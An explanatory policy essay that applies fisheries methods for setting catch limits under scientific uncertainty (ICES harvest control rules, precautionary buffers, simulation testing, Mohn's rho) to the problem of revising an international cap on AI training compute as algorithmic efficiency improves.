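The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments around the North Atlantic on how much to catch. Its estimate for mackerel draws on catch records, tagging data from 1998 to 2006 and three survey indices, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*. For one index, researchers sample the sea for eggs every three years and estimate how many adults laid them. Scientists also read the ages of sampled fish from growth rings in their ear bones. They give catch records from before 2000 less weight because they suspect boats seriously underreported their catches.

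An assessment model turns these data into an estimate of the stock. It follows the fish born in each year as they grow older and die:

fish next year = fish this year × e^−(F + M)

F is the death rate from fishing, and M is the death rate from everything else. If F is 0.2 and M is 0.15, 705 of every 1,000 fish of one age are still alive a year later. A computer searches for the past fish numbers and death rates that best reproduce the catches, ages and survey results.

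Scientists then compare the estimate with the reference points defined in ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022). FMSY is the fishing pressure that gives the largest catch over the long term. Blim is the level of the spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) below which there is a high risk that the stock will produce too few young. MSY Btrigger (the trigger) is higher and marks the bottom of the range in which a stock fished at FMSY normally fluctuates. Because conditions in the sea change, ICES considers these values valid for only five to ten years.

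The last step is a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns the stock estimate into a catch limit. ICES's rule has two main parts:

spawning stock at or above the trigger: F = FMSY

spawning stock below the trigger: F = FMSY × spawning stock / trigger

If the stock falls to half the trigger, the fleet may take only about half the usual share of it. The catch limit is then about a quarter of what it would be at the trigger, so it falls faster than the stock does. If the reduced fishing pressure would still leave the stock below Blim, ICES advises a catch small enough to bring it back to Blim by the end of the forecast. If the stock would stay below Blim even without fishing, ICES advises zero catch.

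The mackerel advice for 2026 shows how the rule works. FMSY for mackerel is 0.191, at which boats would take about 17% of the fish of the main ages in a year if nothing else killed them. The spawning stock was about two thirds of the trigger, so the rule cut F to 0.127. Even at that F, the forecast put the stock below Blim in 2027, so ICES advised a further cut.

| Basis for the catch | F | Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below Blim in 2027 |
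|---|---|---|---|
| FMSY | 0.191 | 435,390 | 65% |
| FMSY, cut in proportion to the stock | 0.127 | 299,010 | 57% |
| Return to Blim by 2027 | 0.072 | 174,357 | 50% |

The final figure was 70% lower than the catch ICES had advised for 2025, as The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse* (2025) reported. Much of that cut came from changing which years were used to forecast the number of young fish. The Pelagic Advisory Council, through which fishing companies and other interest groups advise the European Union, explains the dispute in a statement (PelAC (2026)). ICES's working group had used 2014 to 2024. The group that drafted the advice asked for 2017 to 2024 instead, which lowered the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes. The rule magnifies such a change because it prescribes different steps for forecasts just above and just below Blim.

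Replacing the model can change a stock estimate even more. ICES's old model put western horse mackerel below Blim, and ICES advised catching none. The model that replaced it in 2024 put the same stock near the trigger, according to PelAC (2025).

### A buffer for scientific error

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the American West Coast, lowers its limits to allow for errors in the estimate. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch above which the fleet would be overfishing. The council then sets the allowable catch no higher than this:

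allowable catch = overfishing limit × e^(z × σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the scientific error on a logarithmic scale, and z depends on the accepted risk, p, the probability the council will tolerate of setting the allowable catch above the true overfishing limit.

To derive the formula, suppose the logarithm of the true limit follows a normal distribution, centred on the logarithm of the estimate, with standard deviation σ. The allowable catch is too high whenever the true limit lies below it. The probability of this is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of

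ln(allowable catch / overfishing limit) / σ

The council wants this area to equal p, so the expression must equal z, the point on the curve with an area of p to its left. Solving for the allowable catch gives the formula.

At an accepted risk of 50%, z is 0 and there is no buffer. At 40%, z is −0.253. With σ at 0.36, the multiplier is e^(−0.253 × 0.36), or 0.913, so the limit falls by about 9%. Ralston, Punt and colleagues used this example to illustrate their method in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (2011). They derived the 0.36 from how much estimates of the spawning stock varied within and between assessments of West Coast species. According to *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), they used errors in past stock size as a stand-in for errors in the overfishing limit.

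The council doubles σ for stocks with poorer data and doubles it again for those with the poorest. The table shows how far the formula cuts the limit in each case.

| Accepted risk | σ = 0.36 | σ = 0.72 | σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 40% | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 25% | 22% | 38% | 62% |
| 5% | 45% | 69% | 91% |

*Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) uses the values in the top left corner, a risk (p) of 45% and a σ of 0.36, for the best-studied stocks. The resulting 4% cut is small for an estimate that is typically wrong by a third or more. It follows from choosing a p that accepts nearly even odds of overfishing. That choice is a matter of policy, unlike the scientific task of estimating σ, and anyone can see who made it.

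ICES applies a similar buffer to stock size instead of catch. For hake, ICES (2025) multiplies a Blim of 61,563 tonnes by e^(1.645 × 0.147) to get a precautionary level of 78,405 tonnes. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk, which is much stricter than the American council's 45%.

All these buffers are based on the assumption that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If scientists consistently overestimate a stock, the true risk is higher than the managers chose.

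### Testing a rule before adopting it

Each catch limit changes the stock, and the stock changes the next limit, so it is hard to tell from a rule's formula how the rule will perform over decades. Management strategy evaluation tests the whole cycle by simulation. Analysts write several models of a fishery in which they know the true size of the stock. They generate catch records and surveys with realistic errors, then use the rule they are testing to calculate a limit from those data alone. A simulated fleet takes its catch, the stock grows or shrinks, and the next year begins. After many runs, the analysts compare the candidate rules. They generally prefer a rule that does tolerably well in every model to one that does best in a single model and badly in the others.

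The simulations also quantify the trade-offs of caution. *Evaluating the impact of buffers to account for scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes such a test for red king crab in Bristol Bay, Alaska, in which analysts could calculate how each size of buffer would affect catches, revenue and the chance of overfishing.

Mackerel still has no internationally agreed long-term strategy. *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel*, from 2026, is a request for ICES to simulate candidate rules over ten years. Some of the rules include a minimum level of fishing pressure. ICES has to compare these with a version that has no minimum, and report how long the stock would take to get back above Blim and above the trigger. Governments would then know, before agreeing to a minimum, how much this concession to the fleet would delay recovery.

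The International Whaling Commission developed its catch limit algorithm through simulations of this kind in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The algorithm needs only past catches and estimates of the number of whales. As Ralston and colleagues describe, it produces a probability distribution for the limit and uses a value close to the 40th percentile. Less certain estimates generally lead to a lower limit, which gives whalers a reason to support better surveys. If nobody surveys the whales for long enough, the procedure phases out the catch. But the commission has never used it to set commercial limits, because its moratorium on commercial whaling has been in force since 1986.

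Governments have used a rule tested in simulations to manage southern bluefin tuna. The fishery's commission adopted the rule in 2011 and has set catches in three-year blocks since then. It had chosen an earlier rule in 2005 but abandoned it after reviews pointed to large unreported catches over many years. The simulations for that earlier rule had relied on false data and hadn't included this kind of cheating, so they couldn't protect against it.

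### When the estimate is wrong

The best-known failure of stock assessment involved northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists estimated the stock partly from commercial catch rates, the amount of fish that boats caught for a given effort. As the stock shrank, the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that the boats could still find, so catch rates stayed high. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and lifted the moratorium only in 2024.

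A simple formula shows how this misleads an assessment:

catch rate = q × stock^β

If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If β is 0.5 and the stock falls to a quarter of its former size, the catch rate only halves. A scientist who assumes proportionality will estimate the remaining stock at twice its true size. Better equipment, which raises q, makes the error worse. If q doubles over the same period, the catch rate doesn't change, even though three quarters of the fish have gone.

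Scientists can check whether a model keeps making the same kind of error. They remove the most recent years of data, run the model again, and compare the result for the last remaining year with the estimate for that year from the full data. They repeat this for several cut-off years. Mohn's rho, named after the fisheries scientist Robert Mohn, is the average proportional difference:

ρ = average of (estimate from shortened data − estimate from full data) / estimate from full data

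If the shortened data give 120, 130 and 110 thousand tonnes for three years, and the full data give 100 thousand for each, then ρ is 0.2. This means the model tends to overstate the latest stock by 20%. A value near zero doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because the estimates from the shortened and full data could be wrong by the same amount.

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, made a similar comparison using the assessments that managers actually received. They compared 756 past estimates for 230 stocks with the figures for the same years in the latest assessments. To compare stocks of different sizes, they divided each estimate by the stock's historical maximum. The old estimates were 11.5% too high on average, but half were either below 0.9 times or above 1.32 times the latest figure, and 8.5% were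 more than double it. Changes from one assessment to the next were far larger than the uncertainty ranges that individual models gave.

The errors were largest for the stocks in most danger. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks were about twice as high as they should have been, while those for unfished or barely fished stocks were about a fifth too low. The overestimates for overfished stocks were largest in the final year of each assessment, the year managers rely on. Flat trends therefore looked like recoveries, which disappeared in later assessments. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their historical maximum, compared with 13 in the official assessments.

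They suspect that models with more than 40 parameters and settings fit the data too closely, and that scientists may choose settings that agree with their expectations. They found no sign that newer assessments are less biased. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, conclude that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they recover.

The study treats the latest assessment as the truth, although it will also have errors. This may exaggerate the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. If the latest estimate is too low, the stock is more likely to count as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high by comparison. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because errors in an assessment often affect neighbouring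 years too. The 11.5% average doesn't depend on how they classified the stocks.

A buffer designed for random error does little to correct a twofold bias. If scientists overestimate both a collapsed stock and its overfishing limit by a factor of two, a 9% cut still leaves the limit at about 1.8 times the correct level.

### Recoveries, and limits above the advice

Flawed estimates may be much better than none. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and his colleagues examined the assessed stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed target levels. Regions with less developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. According to UW News' *Fisheries management is actually working, global analysis shows*, the team also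 compared the stocks' condition with records of management in about 30 countries and found that stocks did better where management was more intensive.

This evidence is imperfect, because countries that manage their fisheries intensively differ from the others in many ways, and the recovery figures come from the same kind of assessments that Edgar's team distrusts. But an average bias of 11.5% is much too small to explain a threefold difference in harvest rates. The claim that stocks have reached their targets is less certain, because they are close enough to the targets that the result depends on how the data are averaged. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, combined the data in ten ways. Six showed a recovery, and the result depended partly on whether large stocks were given more weight than small ones. Up to 48% of individual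 stocks were still below their targets.

Governments can also ignore a good estimate. The countries that fish for mackerel have been unable to agree on how to divide the catch that ICES recommends, so each sets its own quota. As a result, catches averaged 39% above the advice over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*.

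The pattern continued in 2026, when Russia gave itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which it counted as 22.5% of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026). Those figures imply a total of about 300,000 tonnes, 72% more than ICES had advised. When experts disagree in public, governments can choose the number they prefer, and Russia's implied total is close to the 299,010 tonnes that ICES would have advised under the more optimistic assumption about young fish.

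The other members of the regional fisheries commission then voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters. The EU, Britain and Iceland planned to close their ports to Russian ships carrying mackerel caught above that amount. They could impose the limit without Russia's consent because fishing boats need ports and fuel. For 2027, the commission set the total catch limit at the 352,938 tonnes ICES had advised, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

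Governments sometimes set catch limits below what scientists advise. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reported that EU ministers raised the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring by 71% but kept it under the recommended level.

### What carries over to a training cap

Simulation testing is probably the most useful method for a technical body to borrow. The body could simulate developers whose true efficiency it knows, including some that work in secret, and give its analysts only late and noisy data about them. It could add sudden efficiency gains as large as the transformer's 7x. For each candidate rule, it would count how often a training run that obeys the rule exceeds the agreed capability ceiling. The tuna case suggests that the body should also simulate false reports and ask outsiders to think of ways to cheat.

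Mohn's rho would work for E as well. Because private gains become known late, the first estimate for any year will probably be too low. Suppose the body repeatedly estimates E at 3 and later revises each estimate to 4. Then ρ is −0.25. Some fisheries scientists correct a new estimate by dividing it by 1 + ρ, which here would turn 3 into 4 and lower the cap from 3.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The buffer formula could cover the random error that remains.

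Fisheries' limits on yearly changes are a poor fit for compute caps. Fishing companies want to plan ahead, so some management plans restrict how much a catch limit can change in one year. The EU's plan for southern hake allows a change of up to 20%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026). If efficiency grows 3x a year and the body can cut the compute cap by only 20% a year, the cap will be 2.4 times as high as it should be after one year and 5.8 times after two.

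Fisheries scientists can rely on gradual changes to catch limits because biology limits how fast most stocks can change. A stock usually contains fish born in several different years, so one bad year doesn't empty it. In the data of Edgar and colleagues, estimated stocks changed from one year to the next by a factor of only 1.12 on average, and by 2.1 in the most extreme case. An estimate that was perfect a year ago is therefore still a good guide to the current stock. No known law limits jumps in training efficiency in the same way.

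Fishery surveys have no close equivalent in AI either. A research ship can return to the same places every year and sample them in the same way, whatever the fishing fleet reports. The body's reference training runs are also independent of what developers claim, but they can only measure recipes that the body has. A government with a secret recipe would try to keep it out of those runs, a problem that surveys of fish don't have.

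Many errors in fisheries are also reversible. If managers allow too much fishing one year, they can allow less the next, and the stock usually grows back, though this can take decades, as northern cod shows. Lowering a training cap after a dangerous model has been trained doesn't make that model safe. A catch limit also covers the whole fleet, so one boat that cheats takes a small part of a large stock. A training cap applies to each run, so a single run above it could defeat its purpose.

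Catch limits are also easier to accept because stocks can recover. ICES roughly doubled its mackerel advice for 2027, a year after the 70% cut, because the spawning stock had risen back above Blim, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. Fishing nations that accept a cut can therefore expect larger catches later. AI developers can't expect a lowered cap to rise again in the same way, because people don't usually forget a more efficient way to train a model. Unless the parties decide to tolerate more capable models, each new discovery lowers the cap permanently.

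## From an uncertain estimate to a revised cap

The fisheries buffer takes two inputs, a best estimate and a measure of how far off it is likely to be. A technical body would find both hard to choose for training efficiency. Published rates of progress run from 1.6x to 60x a year, and most of their error ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. Before using any of them to revise a cap, the body would have to work out why the rates differ, since only some kinds of error shrink as data accumulate.

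### Why the published rates differ

| Source | Period | Method | What counts | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | Public model designs and filtered web text | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.65x (one standard deviation) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Small training runs, extrapolated | Mainly architecture and the balance of size and data | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x, if the difference in slopes is off by 25% |
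| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Regression on compute, date and developer | Progress that all developers shared | 3.5x | None for the yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues, capability index | Up to 2025 | Index scores compared with compute | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x to 50x across three model families |
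| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Lines through record holders | Pretraining and post-training | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x (80%), around Scher's own guess of 20x |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Judgement after a survey | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The last row comes from Ho's survey of February 2026, in which the error ranges run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The survey also lists a 2025 estimate of 3x by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x. Ho thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because quite different approaches all suggest that it is possible. But he also questions his own figure. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't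 look that different. He suspects better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of this, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

Part of the spread is sampling error, because a study includes only some of the models or training runs it could have. Scher tested for this by removing one record holder at a time and redrawing each line. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 8x to 33x at an index score of 20, where eight models set the line, and from 1.2x to 10,000,000x at a score of 10, where only three did.

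Sampling error can't explain the whole table, though. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has the narrowest interval because it repeats its runs with different random starting points. By that interval, the 2024 study's 3x is about 13 standard deviations away. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes the gap to its runs being too small for some techniques to help, and to testing models on fairly easy questions. It adds that limited tuning makes the true uncertainty larger than its error bars.

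Even a published sampling error may later be revised. Ho and colleagues originally reported that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. When they recalculated the interval with updated data, the upper end rose to 64x but the central estimate stayed the same. The 2x to 6x range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is close to the original, narrower interval.

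Model error comes from the assumptions used to turn data into a rate, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. For example, Ho and colleagues' main method gives 6x a year, but an ordinary regression on their capability index gives 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x that just excludes 6x. The gap is smaller in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where multiplying the separate gains from data and model design gives 1.9x a year and training the 2025 design on the 2025 data gives 1.6x.

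The most important assumption for a cap is that a technique saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity, which attributes to technology any growth that the inputs don't explain. The paper argues that this approach is wrong for AI because improvements have so far favoured large runs. In its extreme example, where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until training compute increases.

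Under a cap, T is fixed, so in this extreme case E would rise for a while and then stop. Real progress may not stop this way. The paper suggests that researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. But the compute of the largest runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a rate of progress measured during that growth may not hold once the growth stops.

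The rates also differ because they measure different things. The 1.6x covers public recipes and filtered web text, while Scher's figures include distillation and post-training and follow only the most efficient models. Even matching rates may not measure the same thing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three well-known figures that all imply a halving time of six to eight months: the 2024 study's result, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year, and the 3x from *The Price of Progress*. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence, partly because the 3x figure is about running models, not training them.

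Averaging the rows would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning. The body could instead treat the mismatch as a separate source of uncertainty, as Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* does. That model starts from the rate for image classifiers, 2.5x a year with an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6x, then applies a separate multiplier because progress towards more general systems may be faster or slower. It would be simpler to start from the row that best matches the cap. Ho's guess includes better data and post-training, as E should, although it doesn't specifically describe the most efficient developer.

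### Two years of uncertain progress

Both ends of Ho's interval are a factor of five from his central guess of 10x, so the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of the yearly gain follows a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is then

σ = ln 5 / 1.28 = 1.26

Under the central guess, a cap of 10^24 effective FLOP becomes 10^23 FLOP after one year. The range after two years depends on how the first year's error relates to the second's.

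Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate that nobody knows. If the rate is 2x, E is 4 after two years, and if it is 50x, E is 2,500. The 80% range for the cap therefore runs from 2.5 × 10^23 down to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Now suppose that each year's rate is a separate draw from Ho's distribution. A fast year will often follow a slow one and partly cancel it, so E lies between about 10 and 970. In general, after n years:

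constant but unknown rate: standard deviation of ln E = n × σ

independent yearly rates: standard deviation of ln E = √n × σ

| Years | Central cap in FLOP | 80% range, constant rate | 80% range, independent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | the same |
| 2 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^21 to 9.7 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 10^21 | 8 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^22 |

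The truth probably lies between the two cases. Real progress varies from year to year, but model error and a poor choice of measure recur every year. Ho's doubts are mostly about thin data and questionable assumptions, so the wider range is safer for planning.

One advantage of a constant rate is that the body can learn it. If the body measures E accurately after the first year and gets 3, a constant rate implies an E of 9 after the second. If the years are independent, the first measurement doesn't help predict the second year, and the body again faces an uncertainty of 2x to 50x, now starting from an E of 3.

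In both cases, comparing the newest recipe directly with the stored reference models replaces the accumulated error with the error of a single measurement. The body then needs a published rate only for the months since that measurement. If τ is the error of the measurement and t is its age in years, the combined error with a constant unknown rate is

√(τ² + (σ × t)²)

A measurement that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 has a τ of 0.41. If it is three months old, the combined error is 0.51, less than half the 1.26 for a full year of projection.

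Better measurement of the rate of efficiency progress would also be useful outside the treaty. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating itself with a fixed amount of hardware. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

### A buffer for training compute

With the fisheries formula, the cap becomes

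cap in FLOP = (10^24 / E) × e^(z × σ)

Here E is the central estimate, and z again depends on the accepted risk, which is now the probability that the cap is too loose. The table applies the formula to Ho's guess after one and two years, assuming the rate is unknown but constant. The last column assumes that the body measured E at 5.6 three months ago and has projected it to 10.

| Accepted risk | One year of projection | Two years of projection | Measurement three months old |
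|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 40% | 7.3 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| 25% | 4.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^20 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| 5% | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^22 |

At an accepted risk of 40%, a fishing limit falls by 9% when σ is 0.36, but the compute cap falls by 27% after one year because Ho's σ is three and a half times as large. Ho's σ is closer to the value the Pacific council uses for the fish stocks with the poorest data. At a 10% risk, the cap is 2.6 times as high when it is based on a three-month-old measurement as when it is based on a year of projection, so developers who want a higher cap would have a reason to help the body measure E.

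The buffer is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. Fisheries scientists can calculate σ from decades of revised assessments, whereas Ho's comes from his own judgement. Scher's interval of 2x to 200x implies a σ of 1.8, which gives a cap of 5 × 10^21 FLOP after one year at a 10% risk. In the discussion of Scher's analysis, the critic gave an 80% interval for the same forecast equivalent to a fall of about 4x to 63x, which would put the cap at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The buffered caps differ by a factor of three even though the central forecasts differ by less than a factor of two. The parties would have to agree on whose uncertainty to use, and a government that wants a looser cap would have a reason to claim less uncertainty.

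A buffer also limits how often the cap is too loose, but it doesn't limit how far effective compute can exceed the agreed limit when that happens. With a 10% risk and one year of projection, the cap is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If E is 300, the top of the range in Ho's survey, a lawful run can reach 6 × 10^24 effective FLOP, six times the agreed limit.

The normal distribution may also make extreme gains look too unlikely. Ho is sceptical that automated AI research would improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude (100,000x) in a year, but he gives it about a 15% chance. Under the distribution used to set the buffer, that gain is more than seven standard deviations above 10x, which makes it practically impossible. The buffer therefore covers ordinary uncertainty about the current trend but offers almost no protection if AI systems take over the research.

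### What each kind of mistake costs

The accepted risk should depend on how bad it is to set the cap too high compared with too low. Suppose the harm grows steadily with the size of the error, so that each factor of two above the correct cap costs a certain amount (the loose cost), and each factor of two below it costs another (the tight cost). Write p for the probability that the cap is too loose. Lowering the cap slightly helps with probability p and hurts with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing until

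p × loose cost = (1 − p) × tight cost

Solving for p gives the accepted risk:

p = tight cost / (tight cost + loose cost)

If a cap that is too loose is as bad as one that is too tight, p is 50% and no buffer is needed. Setting p at 40% means treating a loose cap as 1.5 times as bad as a tight one. At 10% it is 9 times as bad, and at 1% it is 99 times as bad.

The main argument for a low p, from Barnett, is that training a dangerous model is close to irreversible, because states couldn't verify that nobody had kept a copy. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the chips that run AI as well as those that train it, possibly down to small clusters. Barnett adds that governments might not recognize the point of no return until they had passed it, so he advises them to act conservatively and not wait for clearer signals.

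The harm from a loose cap probably doesn't grow steadily as the cap gets looser. MIRI set its limit below the training compute of models that already existed, and Barnett's plan lets people keep running today's systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. The largest of these probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A cap three times too loose would allow another model like DeepSeek-V3, and one 100 times too loose would allow a model comparable to the largest of today's systems. An even looser cap would allow models beyond today's largest, whose risks are unknown.

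The chance of a 100-fold error is therefore a useful second test. With Ho's distribution and no buffer, it is about 1 in 8,000 after one year of projection but 1 in 30 after two. Both figures are probably too low, because the normal distribution makes extreme gains so unlikely. A low chance of such an error doesn't entitle the body to use up the margin below existing models. The parties chose that margin because they don't know where the danger begins, and it may also be needed to guard against an illicit developer.

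A cap that is too tight prevents research that developers could have done safely. Barnett mentions possible scientific and medical breakthroughs, and he expects restraint to become less popular as people come to depend on AI. Most of this research is only delayed, because a developer can carry out the forbidden run once the body raises the cap, but the delay could still harm patients who needed a treatment sooner. A series of needless cuts to the cap could also persuade a government to leave the agreement, which might end the cap altogether.

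Excessive caution can also make a cap harder to enforce. With the estimate projected two years ahead, accepting a 10% risk gives a cap of 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which the largest cluster left unmonitored under MIRI's draft could reach in seven hours. Lowering the cap further would add little safety unless inspectors could also monitor smaller clusters.

A 40% risk is hard to defend for a ban meant to prevent something irreversible, because accepting it implies that a cap that is too loose is only slightly worse than one that is too tight. A risk of 10% or less is better suited to such a ban. The body can be this cautious if it measures E often. With a three-month-old measurement, even a 1% risk gives a cap of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still within the range that inspectors monitor. After a year of projection, the same risk gives a cap of 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below that range.

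### Testing additions to the rule

Negotiators might want to add to this formula, for instance to give developers stable limits or to stop one bad estimate from moving the cap too far. The body can test each addition on invented histories in which it knows the true E. In the example below, it measures E every six months and publishes each result six months later, so the cap always reflects efficiency from half a year earlier. For simplicity, the measurements contain no errors and there is no buffer. Each entry gives the error in the cap after two years.

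| Rule | No progress | 3x a year | 10x a year | 3x a year, plus a sudden 7x gain after 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 10x a year and never measure | 100x too tight | 11x too tight | correct | 1.6x too tight |
| Use the latest measurement | correct | 1.7x too loose | 3.2x too loose | 12x too loose |
| Use it only if E has changed at least 2x since the last revision | correct | 3x too loose | 3.2x too loose | 21x too loose |
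| Use it, but cut the cap by at most half in any year | correct | 2.6x too loose | 25x too loose | 18x too loose |
| Use it, and project forward at 10x a year | 3.2x too tight | 1.8x too tight | correct | 3.8x too loose |

Requiring the estimate to change by a minimum amount before the cap is revised is meant to stop the cap from following noise. If two measurements are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent, they will differ by more than 2x almost a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. A threshold of 2.6x, which is tolerable, would reduce these false alarms to 10%. If the body used independent estimates as uncertain as Ho's guess, it would need a threshold of 19x to achieve the same rate. At 10x a year, E would take 15 months to grow that much, and the cap would be too loose the whole time. So a minimum change can work with good measurements,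 but not with estimates as uncertain as the published rates.

A maximum step works less well, because better measurement doesn't fix it. To keep up with nine tenths of the rates that Ho considers possible, the rule would have to allow a 50-fold cut in one year, which would hardly be a limit. Sudden gains cause the same problem. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques usually give gains of between 5x and 30x, according to Epoch AI's list of estimates. If the cap could at most halve each year, it would take three years to offset a 5x gain and five years to offset a 30x gain, even with no other progress.

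Requiring two separate measurements to agree and changing the cap in small steps both make more sense when a new estimate would raise the cap. The body could apply these rules only to increases and let cuts take effect at once. The cap would then tend to follow the highest of several noisy estimates of E. With five measurements, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the cap would end up too tight by a factor of about 1.6. That is a small drawback if a cap that is too loose is nine times as bad as one that is too tight.

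Correcting the cap is easy if the body always compares new recipes directly with the reference models, since old mistakes then don't carry over. But a corrected cap doesn't undo training already done under the old one. Suppose the body put E at 3 when the right figure was 10. It would have allowed runs of up to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP when the limit should have been 10^23. Inspectors would have approved every declared run up to the higher limit, so the body could look up the runs between the two limits and test the resulting models.

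Another kind of correction adjusts new estimates for a bias found in old ones, as fisheries scientists do for fish stocks using Mohn's rho. This requires a long record when the estimates are noisy. Suppose the body's first estimates of E are on average a quarter too low. If individual estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the body needs about eight revisions, or two years of quarterly estimates, to distinguish the bias from chance. With errors as large as Ho's, it would need about 76 revisions, or 19 years. By then training methods would have changed so much that the old bias might no longer apply.

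Simulation handles large errors best, because the body can compare how rules perform across many possible rates without knowing the true one. In the table, projecting the latest measurement forward comes closest to doing tolerably well across all the histories. That result depends on the assumed lag and on which histories are included. A full test would add measurement errors and buffers, and should include a history in which efficiency stops improving because compute has stopped growing, as in the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

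Every rule in the table fails in one scenario, where automated research raises E by 100,000x in a year. The correct cap would then be 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about ten minutes. The parties would have to control the chips themselves, or the research that makes them so productive.

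## Whether estimates could be fast and credible enough to bind

A formula for revising the cap helps only if governments accept the value of E it uses. A government whose developers want to train larger models will argue that E is too high, and a government that fears a rival's secret work will argue that it is too low. If governments reopen negotiations over every new value, the cap will become outdated. The estimate therefore has to be credible enough that even those who wanted a different value accept it quickly.

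### Five tests for an estimate

An estimate should meet five conditions before it changes a legal limit. The parties should fix the method before anyone sees the results. A government that distrusts the technical body should be able to repeat the work and get the same answer. The answer should stay about the same when different analysts do the work or a few data points change. The body should check its old estimates against later evidence and publish how accurate they were. And the estimate should be ready before the gain it measures has made the cap useless.

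| Test | Comparing published models | Reference training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Method fixed in advance | Only until the benchmarks saturate | Yes, apart from the choice of recipes to test |
| Repeatable by a rival | The calculation is, but many compute figures are guesses | Yes for public recipes; private ones need a sealed facility |
| Stable | No | Probably, with full-size runs and equal tuning |
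| Scored against later evidence | Yes, through forecasts | Yes, as older secret recipes come to light |
| Ready in time | Quick to calculate, but only after a model's release | About three months |

Anyone can download published scores and rerun an analyst's code, but the result may depend heavily on small choices. On the capability index, for example, the estimated yearly gain was 4x with one family of Llama models and 20x with another. A rival government could therefore find a defensible choice that gives the answer it wants.

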